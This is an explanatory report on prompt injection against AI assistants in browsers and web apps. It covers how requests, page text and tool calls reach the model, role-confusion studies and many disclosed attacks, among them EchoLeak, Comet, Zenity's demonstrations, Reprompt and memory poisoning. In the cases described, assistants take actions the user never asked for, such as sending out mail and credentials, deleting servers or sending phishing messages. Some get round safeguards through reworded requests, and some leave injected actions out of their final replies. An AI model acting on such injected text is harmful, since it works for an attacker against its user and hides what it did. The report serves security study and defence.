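# Prompt injection through in-page AI assistants that can use tools

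## What an in-page assistant is and how a request reaches it

An in-page assistant is an AI model offered inside a web application, a browser panel or a browser extension. The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. The assistant has access to the content of web pages and can use tools, which are functions such as reading a page, clicking a button or sending an email. Ordinary software runs a tool when the model outputs a request for it. People use these assistants to summarise articles, compare products, fill in forms and deal with their mail.

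Prompt injection is an attack in which someone other than the user steers a model by putting instructions in its input. If the model is a chatbot without tools, the damage is usually a bad answer. If it is an assistant with tools, the attacker can get it to send email or make purchases, often from accounts where the user is already signed in.

### The main forms

The simplest in-page assistant is a chat panel that the maker of a web application builds into its pages. In Gmail, for example, Google's Gemini panel beside the inbox can search the user's mail, summarise a thread and draft a reply. Smaller sites can build something similar. Since version 148, released in May 2026, Chrome has let any web page send prompts to a small language model on the user's own computer. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* points out that the page's code writes the whole prompt and can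 mix developer instructions, user input and page text in any way.

A browser's side panel sits outside any single site. Gemini in Chrome reads the user's open tabs and connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*. Its auto browse feature also lets it click buttons, fill in forms and move between sites.

An extension is software that a user adds to a browser. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that also opens in a side panel, but what it can do depends on permissions that the user grants at installation. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, one permission lets Claude read text on web pages, another lets it click, type and take screenshots, and others cover opening tabs, downloading files and running scheduled tasks. Tools can differ even between modes of one product. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains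 control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that OpenAI's ChatGPT extension can send messages, fill in forms and download files in Work mode but can only read tabs in Chat mode.

Finally, some browsers are designed around an assistant that navigates by itself. Perplexity's Comet can read several tabs together, submit forms and carry out multi-step errands such as booking travel, according to the United Nations University's overview, *Perplexity Comet*. Perplexity has since started requiring separate credits for browser control, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. OpenAI's rival browser, Atlas, still appears in research papers, but OpenAI was withdrawing it after ten months, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*.

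These forms overlap a good deal. Gemini's side panel can navigate by itself, and the open-source browser BrowserOS implements its assistant as a built-in extension. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions and found a common layout in which a panel takes the user's input, a privileged background program communicates with the model, and separate processes display web pages. Closed-source browsers are much harder to inspect, so it is less certain how closely Comet or Gemini in Chrome follows this layout.

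### How a browser keeps websites apart

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that run when the page loads. A user may have a bank open in one tab and a stranger's site in the next, so browsers need a rule about which scripts may access which data. The rule depends on the page's origin, which is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port (a number that identifies one service on that host). Two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Two pages in the same folder of a site share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page do not, and neither do host names with and without the leading "www".

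The same-origin policy is the browser rule that restricts one origin's access to another's data. The browser labels a page's scripts with the page's origin. When a script tries to read another page's data, the browser compares the two origins and refuses unless they match. The policy covers only automatic transfers. A user who copies an account number from one tab and pastes it into another does not violate it, because a person saw the transfer and chose to make it.

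Site isolation adds a second barrier by running each website's pages in a separate process, called a renderer process, so that an attacker who takes over the software displaying one site still cannot read another site's data. A "site" here is broader than an origin, so Chrome lets subdomains of one registered domain share a process. Chrome adopted site isolation in 2018. Lee and colleagues credit it with neutralising 94 bugs, reported over the preceding four years, that let one site's script reach into another site, while increasing memory use by 9% to 13%.

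An extension works with web pages through its content script, which runs inside the pages a user visits and can read and change what is on them. Chrome keeps the content script in an "isolated world", as *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) explains, so the page's own scripts cannot call the extension's functions. But because the content script still shares a renderer process with the page, Chrome gives it few special powers beyond storage and sending messages to the extension's background program. That program does the privileged work in a different process, under an origin that belongs to the extension alone.

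### From a typed request to a sent email

Suppose a BrowserOS user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the assistant to email a summary of the article. Lee and colleagues open their paper with this example. Because it involves no attack, it is a good way to see who can write to each channel along the request's route.

The user types requests into the assistant's panel. In a sound design, only the user and the assistant's own code can write there. The panel also has the extension's own origin, which no website can take on.

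The panel then passes the request to the background program over a messaging channel run by the browser. Content scripts in open pages can also send messages over this channel. The browser labels each message with the sender's origin, which it looks up in its own table of processes and origins, so even an attacker who has taken over a page's renderer process cannot falsify the label. The background program still has to check the label, but in the products that Lee and colleagues studied, it generally accepted any message of the right type as the user's request without checking who sent it.

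Next the background program assembles the context, which is all the text and images given to the model for one reply. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The program sends the context over the network to the model, which is often run by another company. An access key identifies the customer but doesn't show who wrote each part of the context. The model relies on message roles for that.

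A role is a label on a message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, lists "platform" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for those from the application's maker, "user", and "assistant" for the model's own replies. Many interfaces add a "tool" role for results. Two details in the document matter for security: the application, not the model, always sets the role, and the user role is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". So even in 2024, the "user" label did not guarantee that a human had typed the words.

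Roles also determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns every instruction an authority level, and the model should prefer the higher one when two conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a later version, condenses the ranking to platform, developer, user and then guidelines, with untrusted data "ignored by default". This is how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but experiments are needed to measure how reliably any model does so.

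The model cannot open the article by itself, so it replies with a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the tool's input. Only the model writes these calls. The identifier lets the software match the result to the call, but no field records which passage of the context prompted the call, so a call to open Gmail looks the same whether the user's request or a line on a web page led to it.

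The background program runs the tool. A content script collects the article's text, or the browser takes a screenshot, and the result goes back into the context. This channel is by far the most open on the route, because the publisher can write to it, and so can anyone who leaves a comment, buys an advertisement or supplies a script that the page loads. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 per site among the thousand most popular sites.

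Identification is also poor here. The software can identify which page the text came from, but the browser attributes anything a third party's script adds to the page to the page's owner. Iqbal found that this standard method misattributes 58.7% of third-party elements across 1,270 real pages. When the software converts the page into plain text or a single image, the model also cannot reliably distinguish an advertisement from the site's own words.

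The result is at least labeled. Anthropic puts it in a user message, inside a block marked as a tool result, while other companies use a separate tool role. BrowserOS wraps page content in tags that mark it as untrusted.

The model now writes the summary and makes more tool calls to switch to Gmail, enter the recipient, type the text and click send. The software performs each of them in the user's browser. Gmail recognises the user by session cookies, small pieces of data that the browser attaches to every request after sign-in. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that the session authenticates an agent's requests as the user's. Gmail therefore treats the email as sent by the user. This means an attacker who can steer the assistant can act with the user's authority, a problem computer scientists call the confused deputy.

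This harmless errand also carried text from one origin to another without anyone copying it by hand. The same-origin policy did not block this because no script on the news page touched Gmail. Wang and colleagues trace the gap to the interaction history, the running record of instructions, page content and replies that stays available to the model as it moves between sites. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that tested several such browsers, makes a related point about tools. Reading an article brings outside text into the conversation, reading an inbox brings in private data, and sending a message or even opening a link lets data out. An attacker who can combine all of these can steal what the user can see. A designer probably could not forbid the combination outright, because many of the errands people want done need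 it.

### Two routes of attack

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a reader of the news article could post a comment asking the assistant to do something other than summarize the article. The software correctly returns the comment labeled as page content, but the model can still obey it, because requests, labels and page text all reach the model as one input. The model tends to respect the labels because of its training, but no mechanism forces it to.

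The idea dates from 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and on test applications that used GPT-4.

An attacker needs little access to influence an assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that recommend products. The attacker controlled only the text attached to its own product, and could not change the user's instructions or the assistant's tools or permissions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the injected text raised the share of cases in which users accepted the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users were AI simulations, so the figures are better evidence of how much the text influenced the assistant than of how real shoppers would behave.

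In a forged user command, the attacker sends a message that the assistant's software accepts as typed or chosen by the user, for example over the messaging channel between the panel and the background program. The software then gives the attacker's words the user role, so the error occurs in the software before the model reads anything.

Suppose a model read every label correctly and never treated page content as a request. Indirect prompt injection would stop working against it. The comment would arrive labeled as page content, so the model would not follow its instructions and would write the summary the user asked for. But forged commands would work as well as before. Let *c* be the context when the user types a certain request, and *c′* the context when an attacker forges the same request in the same situation. If the software labels both as the user's, then *c* = *c′*. A model's reply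 depends only on its context and some random variation, which has the same odds in both cases, so the model is as likely to carry out the request for the attacker as for the user.

A capable model could probably detect a command that is out of character, such as an order to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, and that would block the crudest forgeries. But users do ask assistants to forward messages and open private documents, so a model that refused every such request would be of little use to them.

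To stop forged commands, Lee and colleagues recommend that the background program accept requests only from the panel's own address and origin. This check stops the forgeries they built, but they acknowledge that it has limited effect on hostile text in a page, because that text reaches the model alongside a genuine request. Their page injections failed whenever the attack needed several actions in a row, while forged commands completed such sequences. The page injections were fairly simple, so their failures are weak evidence about what a more determined attacker could do.

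Some software does not keep the two routes separate. Chrome's interface for web pages, for example, allows a page's code to paste the user's request and the page's text into a single unlabelled message. Even a perfectly discerning model can then tell them apart only by their wording.

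## Page content that the model treats as instructions

Labels such as "user" and "tool" can stop an indirect prompt injection only if the model interprets them correctly and gives them more weight than the text that follows. Models do this unreliably, in large part because of the form of their input.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each reply, the assistant's software turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. The formula has no separate term for who wrote each part of the text, so any information that could help the model distinguish a user's request from a stranger's comment has to be in the sequence.

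The sequence also includes role labels, special tokens that mark where each message starts and which role it has. An outsider usually cannot write these tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that if someone types out a label, the provider's software can split it into ordinary text tokens.

Role labels work only through training, which gave the model a tendency to obey text labeled "user" and to treat text labeled "tool" as information. The model processes the label and the attacker's text together, so the wording of that text can affect whether the model obeys it. The browser's same-origin policy is stronger because no wording on a page can change the result of the browser's check.

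### How models infer who is speaking

A model may ignore a hostile instruction in a web page because it recognises the instruction as page content, which has no authority to give orders, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 paper, examined whether training against injection teaches models to tell roles apart or only to recognise known triggers. The difference matters because an attacker can reword a command until it no longer resembles a known attack, even though it still arrives in a web page.

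Ye and colleagues tried to measure the first ability directly from a model's internal state. They built "role probes", which are simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes internally for one token and estimate which role label that token is under. To train the probes, they placed each of a set of neutral web-crawl passages under five labels in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself.

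The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's private reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, and still scored 83% when they deleted all the labels. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The writing style apparently produced the same internal state as the label, and it outweighed the label when the two conflicted.

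A command in a web page gives the model conflicting signals, because the label marks it as tool output but the wording resembles a user's. Researchers tested this on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B by moving users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label. The messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

The next experiment compared these scores with the model's behaviour. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file. The researchers surrounded the same command with 212 different framings, some of which described it as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The probe can measure this score before the model produces any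 output.

Injected text that imitated the model's own reasoning also worked. In a similar file-stealing test on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. Ordinary injected commands had succeeded in 0% to 2%, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the imitation in a plainer style, with the argument unchanged, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues add that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, but think these models do so by rejecting reasoning that sounds wrong and still misidentify the role that text comes from.

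These results are good evidence that wording changes how a model represents the source of a text, but weaker evidence that misreading the source explains most injections. A phrase that raises the user score might also make a command more persuasive in some other way, and the probes cover only four open models of modest size.

Another benchmark gives similar evidence from the models' behavior alone. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran 949 combinations of user task and injected task on Qwen3-235B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. A bare command in a tool result succeeded in about 3% to 4% of cases. An older attack from the same benchmark succeeded in 20% to 42% of cases. It presents the command as an urgent note from the user.

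### Where an outsider can write

An assistant with tools reads many pages that strangers can write to, and an attacker can put instructions there. Comment sections are the clearest example. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib used a comment on Reddit, a site they did not control. A shop's page also shows descriptions from sellers and reviews from customers.

Emails and calendar invitations are more convenient for an attacker, who needs only an address and doesn't have to get the user to visit a page. Outsiders can also add text to shared documents and the READMEs of public code projects. An assistant may also read the browser's history, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that an attacker can place false entries there.

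An embedded frame is a page displayed inside another page, as many advertisements are. The same-origin policy still applies between the two, but an assistant may read both as one document. Researchers at the University of Washington got one website to obtain information from another site embedded in it, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet.

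If the assistant works from screenshots, any image on the page can also contain instructions that the model can read, and a filter that inspects only the page's text will miss them.

### What the user does not see

Software that collects a page's text often takes it from the underlying code, which contains material the browser never displays. This may include developers' notes or zero-width characters. Other text is displayed but unreadable, such as white letters on a white background. The comment in the Reddit test was behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it, so the model received words that a person looking at the page would not have seen without clicking.

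Working from screenshots reduces the difference between what the user sees and what the model reads, but does not eliminate it. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet picked up image text too faint for a person to notice.

Developers can't prevent prompt injection simply by deleting all hidden text, because legitimate pages also hide text, for example in collapsed menus and in descriptions for screen readers. Injections can also work through visible text. The same researchers found that Fellou, another AI browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted visible ones.

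Users can miss a command even when it is visible, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the page. If the command is in the fortieth comment, hiding it with white text makes little difference. When an agent browses from a company's servers, the page may never appear on the user's screen.

### Attacks on released products

The best-known early case was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions by searching a company's mail and documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which was developed by the security team Aim Labs and began with one email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything. Once the email was in Copilot's context, its text led the model to look up other internal data and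 put that data into a web request that the attacker could observe. Aim Labs called this an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the company had determined how the model used data from inside it.

The attack passed each of Microsoft's defences. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that it got past a classifier that screens for injections and a filter that removes links from replies. It also relied on the user's software loading images automatically, so that displaying the reply sent a request. A rule limited which servers that software could contact, but the allowed servers included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

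Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finalised its patch in May. The public notice followed on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

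The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden passage in an email led the agent to find private messages and send their contents to the attacker's address. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and any employer monitoring on the user's machine might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

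In Brave's test of Comet the same summer, the user only had to click the summary button while viewing a Reddit page. Comet then followed instructions in a hidden comment, collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail, and posted both in a public reply. The address and code were enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's instructions. Both work at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing a similar assistant.

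Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was fixed. After publishing on August 20, Brave tested again and added that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

The following year Brave found a similar fault in Tabstack, a Mozilla service that sends an AI agent to browse the web from Mozilla's servers. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes how the agent was again asked for a summary. Instead of writing one, it followed instructions in hidden text to go to another site, paste the conversation so far into a form and submit it. Brave reported the fault on May 13, 2026. Mozilla confirmed it the next day and by June 1 had deployed a fix, which Brave verified.

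Mozilla designed the fix on the assumption that page text would sometimes steer the model again. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a check between the model and the browser that stops the agent from filling in free-text or sensitive fields on its own. The agent can still use search boxes and date pickers, but can submit them only to the site it is already on. Mozilla also began marking page extracts and search results as external content, as it already did for raw page snapshots.

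Role confusion may not fully explain the agent's behaviour. In the part of its reasoning that Brave published, the agent correctly described the instructions as embedded in the page but began following them anyway, apparently because it treated them as the proper way to produce the summary. This is a single case, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached a decision. Still, it suggests that a model must not only identify where text came from but also apply the rule that page text has no authority.

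That rule is harder to apply if the user has asked the assistant to do what a page says. In a demonstration called BioShocking, the browser security company LayerX asked six assistants (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude in Chrome) to solve a puzzle on a web page that rewarded wrong answers. All six treated copying the user's login credentials from a private code repository as another step in the game. Even an accurate label would have helped little here, because the user had told the assistants to play by the page's rules. The assistants did not limit that permission to solving the puzzle.

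LayerX had notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had since fixed the problem in Atlas and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. Anthropic had attempted a fix that LayerX said did not work, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not replied. The credentials were test data in a plain text file. LayerX gives no count of repeated attempts, so it is unclear how often each assistant would fail.

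The most damaging demonstrations came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. It published part of this work, which it calls PleaseFix, in March 2026. That August, it presented a larger set of results at the Black Hat security conference, covering Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

According to Zenity, asking Claude in Chrome to summarise the inbox let an attacker obtain the user's mail, share their Google Drive, and take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. In Comet, accepting a calendar invitation led the assistant to read files on the user's computer and give the attacker the contents of a password manager. Gemini deleted servers from a user's cloud account, and Copilot corrupted a database.

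In one test, Atlas, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, followed a link under a social media post and then sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account. In another, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon but did not block its request to Amazon's own shopping assistant, which placed the order on the user's card for delivery to the attacker's address.

Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click". The user doesn't click on anything suspicious, but several of the attacks still begin with an ordinary request to the assistant. As with BioShocking, the demonstrations show that the damage is possible. Zenity doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the demonstrations are a poor basis for ranking the five products.

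Some vendors issued patches, while others said the behaviour was intended, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Perplexity added a software block to stop its assistant from opening local files, but Zenity got around it twice by writing the file's address in forms that the block did not recognise. A software block works regardless of what the model has read, but only if it covers every route to the same data.

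### Harm without a tool call

All these attacks made the assistant act or send data somewhere, but a misleading reply can also do damage by itself. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, researchers opened a web page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then followed instructions in the page and added a false security alert about the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site.

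The model called no tool, and the attacker gained no access to the user's accounts. The alert was dangerous because it appeared inside ChatGPT's reply, below a correct summary, and so looked as if it came from OpenAI. People have learned to distrust strange emails, and their mail software filters many of them. In one version, the reply contained a QR code instead of a link. A user who scans it opens the site on a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings and the password manager's address check don't help.

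The reply could also leak a little information before the user did anything. ChatGPT's page loaded images from addresses in the reply, as Copilot's had in EchoLeak, and each request revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the time to the image's server. This would let an attacker confirm that a particular target had read a particular page. EchoLeak exposed much more than this. The phishing still depends on someone following the link, and Permiso did not test how many people would.

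Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29. OpenAI first said it could not reproduce the problem, then classed a fuller report as not applicable, and later marked that report as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso published its findings on May 29 and did not report a fix.

Restricting tools would not prevent this kind of harm. The display software would have to show which parts of a reply came from the page, or leave the page's addresses as plain text instead of turning them into links and images.

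### What makes an injection more likely to work

Demonstrations are usually chosen because they worked, so controlled trials are a better guide to what matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports 460 trials with agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. The 20 scenarios involved calendars, email, files, permissions and data deletion. In each, a sequence of three tools would complete the user's task, and the injected command appeared in the result of one tool call.

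The command's position had the largest effect. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials when the command was in the first tool result, 20% when it was in the second, 10% when it was in the third, and never when it was in the fourth or fifth. The rate fell mainly because the agent often finished the task before it reached the command, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model becomes harder to divert once a task is under way.

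The counts allow a fairer comparison, limited to the trials in which the agent made enough tool calls to meet the command:

| Position of the command | Trials | Agent reached it | Agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 |

The share of agents that obeyed the command after reaching it hardly changed between the first position (12 of 18) and the second (4 of 7). The later numbers are too small to show whether resistance grows. Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks, but that figure depends on the tasks being this short, because an assistant that reads thirty emails will also reach a command placed in the thirtieth.

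Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the injected command in any trial, partly because it used its tools less. When the command was in the first result, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 trials, so the command never reached it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not obey. That is encouraging, but a model that followed the command 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of not following it in any of 11 trials.

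The wording of the command seemed to matter, though 20 trials per style were too few to be sure. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain request succeeded in 25% of trials, one that claimed authority in 60%, and one that gave the model a new persona in 75%. No differences from the authority style were statistically significant. The step limit made almost no difference. At the first position, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials with a limit of three or five steps and in 65% with a limit of seven.

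An injection may also work better if it fits what the user wants. In the product-recommendation experiments with GPT-5, Wang and colleagues found that correctly linking the product to the user's needs increased acceptance more than adding detail to the proposal did. The attacker did not know those needs. The injected text told the assistant to make the link, and the assistant filled in the details from information it was allowed to read. Everything the assistant said about the product could be true, so a filter for suspicious claims would have little to detect.

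Users may not notice afterwards that an agent has carried out an injected action. In the four models Lee, Kim and Lee tested, agents that returned to the user's task after carrying out such an action often did not mention it in their final reply.

Most of these trials used small or older models and fixed attacks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest assistants. Newer models resist attacks better, but not completely. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 test in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4, and they expect a person who adapts the attack to succeed more often.

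## Commands forged through links and websites

Many AI assistants let a web address contain a prompt, just as search engines put search terms in the address of a results page. When someone opens such a link, the assistant's page loads with the prompt already in the input box. In some products, the page then sends the prompt without waiting for the user. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* reports this behaviour in ChatGPT.

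The simplest way to forge a user command is with a link that contains a prompt. The link's author wrote the prompt, but the software gives it the user role. The security researcher Olejnik points out in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that opening the link amounts to issuing the prompt in the user's session. The attacker only needs someone who is already signed in to click the link, and doesn't need a hostile page for the model to read.

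### CometJacking and Reprompt

LayerX demonstrated the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser and called it CometJacking. The link contained a prompt and a setting that made the assistant search its memory of the user instead of the web. One test link got Comet to copy messages from a connected email account and send them to LayerX's server. Another did the same with calendar invitations.

Two of Perplexity's protections failed to stop the attack. During routine tasks, such as summarising a page, Comet used only the page's content and not the user's stored memory, but this limit didn't apply because the request to read the memory appeared to come from the user. Perplexity also checked outgoing data for sensitive information, but the check recognised such information only in its ordinary form and missed it once the assistant had re-encoded it.

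LayerX reported the flaw on August 27, 2025. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) includes a different account that Perplexity later gave TIME. A spokesperson said that the report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had since independently found and patched the problem. The spokesperson also said nobody had exploited it. The statement did not describe the patch, so it is unclear whether Comet stopped running prompts from links or only improved its check on outgoing data.

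Varonis, a data security company, found a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, which also ran a link's prompt as soon as the page loaded. To get data out, the researchers needed Copilot to request a web address that contained the data, because a server's owner can read every address requested from it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes two safeguards against this. Copilot usually refused to fetch an address without a good reason, but the researchers got around this refusal with misleading wording. Copilot also removed sensitive data from addresses, but only on the first request, so a repeated request went out unaltered.

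The attacker's server could then answer each request with a new instruction based on what Copilot had already revealed. The attack therefore began as a forged user command and continued as an indirect prompt injection, because the later instructions arrived as web content. Inspecting the link would not have shown what the attacker planned to take. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

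According to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, Varonis reported the flaw on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 13, 2026. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but five months after the patch, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that that version's search page also treated text from a link as instructions. The potential damage was greater because the assistant could search an employee's mail, calendar and company files.

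SearchLeak sent data out through an image address in Copilot's reply. Microsoft's software made such code harmless only once the reply was complete, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived and had already requested the image. Microsoft limited which servers could supply images, but the request got around this limit by going through a permitted Microsoft service, as in EchoLeak. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score on the standard severity scale was a medium 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

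### The comparison with cross-site request forgery

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, cross-site request forgery, for decades. In this attack, a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. The browser attaches the visitor's session cookies, so the other site processes the request as if the visitor had meant to send it. Attackers typically use this to change an account's email address or password, transfer money or make purchases, according to LayerX.

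The same-origin policy still lets a page send many kinds of request to other sites, so developers added other defences:

- **Session tokens.** The site puts an unpredictable value, tied to the user's session, into its own forms and rejects any request that lacks it. The attacker's page can send a request, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the value.
- **Sender checks.** With many requests, the browser reports the origin of the page that caused them. The site can refuse requests from other origins, and a script on the attacker's page cannot alter the report.
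- **Cookie restrictions.** A site can tell the browser to leave its session cookies out of most requests that other sites start.

These defences protect an assistant as well as they protect a bank when an outside page tries to send a request directly to the service, for example to add something to the user's memory or start a chat.

Token and origin checks do much less against a prompt in a link, because they identify the page that sent the prompt but not who wrote it. The link opens the assistant's genuine page, which reads the prompt from the address and submits it. The request then has the correct token and origin, even though an attacker wrote the prompt.

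The service could try to check the link when it opens, but it would have little information to judge it by. Under the usual cookie restriction, the browser still sends session cookies when a user clicks a link from one site to another, because people expect to arrive signed in. If the user clicks the link in a separate mail program, no website started the request, so it can look the same to the service as a request for an address the user typed.

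Websites have traditionally followed the convention that opening a link should only display something, and any action with consequences should need a further step. A link to a bank's transfer page might fill in the amount, but the customer still has to confirm the transfer. An assistant that runs a prompt when its page loads breaks this convention.

A forged prompt can also do more than a traditional forged request, where the attacker is limited to the fixed set of requests a site accepts and usually cannot read the reply. With a forged prompt, the attacker can request anything the assistant's tools allow, including having the results sent back. A bank can add extra protection to a few dangerous requests, such as transfers. Protecting an assistant is harder because even an ordinary search of the user's mail becomes dangerous if the next step is to fetch a web address.

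### A forged request that left text in memory

ChatGPT can remember details about a user, such as preferences and current projects, and use them in later chats. In 2025, LayerX reported that a malicious page could use cross-site request forgery to add instructions to this memory if the visitor was signed in to ChatGPT. LayerX withheld the technical details and did not report a fix.

The attack needs only one visit to the page. ChatGPT then uses the stored text in later chats, on every device and browser where the user accesses the account. In LayerX's demonstration, the user later asked ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT added code that would download more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT showed a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss. LayerX also acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes blocks such instructions.

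LayerX presented this as a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser, although it affected ChatGPT users on any browser. LayerX argued that Atlas users were signed in to ChatGPT by default and had little protection against malicious pages. In its test, Atlas blocked 6 of 103 such pages (about 6%), while Chrome blocked 47% and Edge 53%. Those figures indicate how easily a user might reach a malicious page, but not how often the memory attack would work.

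A session token or a sender check should stop an outside page from writing to memory directly, but neither would help if the assistant itself writes the attacker's text there. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how hidden text on a web page led Copilot to save an instruction to the user's memory while summarising the page, a flaw that has since been patched. An attacker can also put such an instruction in a link's prompt, and Microsoft has found companies using prompts to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources.

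Injected text that stays in an assistant's memory also makes recovery harder. After an ordinary account theft, the user can change the password and end all sessions. Varonis points out that neither step removes an instruction from Copilot's memory, so the user has to find the entry and delete it. A record of where each entry came from would make that easier, and would let the software ignore entries that did not come from the user's own messages.

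### ShadowPrompt

ShadowPrompt, an attack named by Koi Security, targeted Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which had more than three million users. A user only had to visit the attacker's page, and the attack did not require a link to the assistant.

Chrome lets an extension receive messages from web pages that its developer chooses to trust. Anthropic had designed one type of message for a demonstration introducing the product to new users. These messages contained a prompt, which the Claude extension gave to Claude as a request from the user. The extension accepted them from claude.ai and all its subdomains, meaning any host whose name ends in ".claude.ai".

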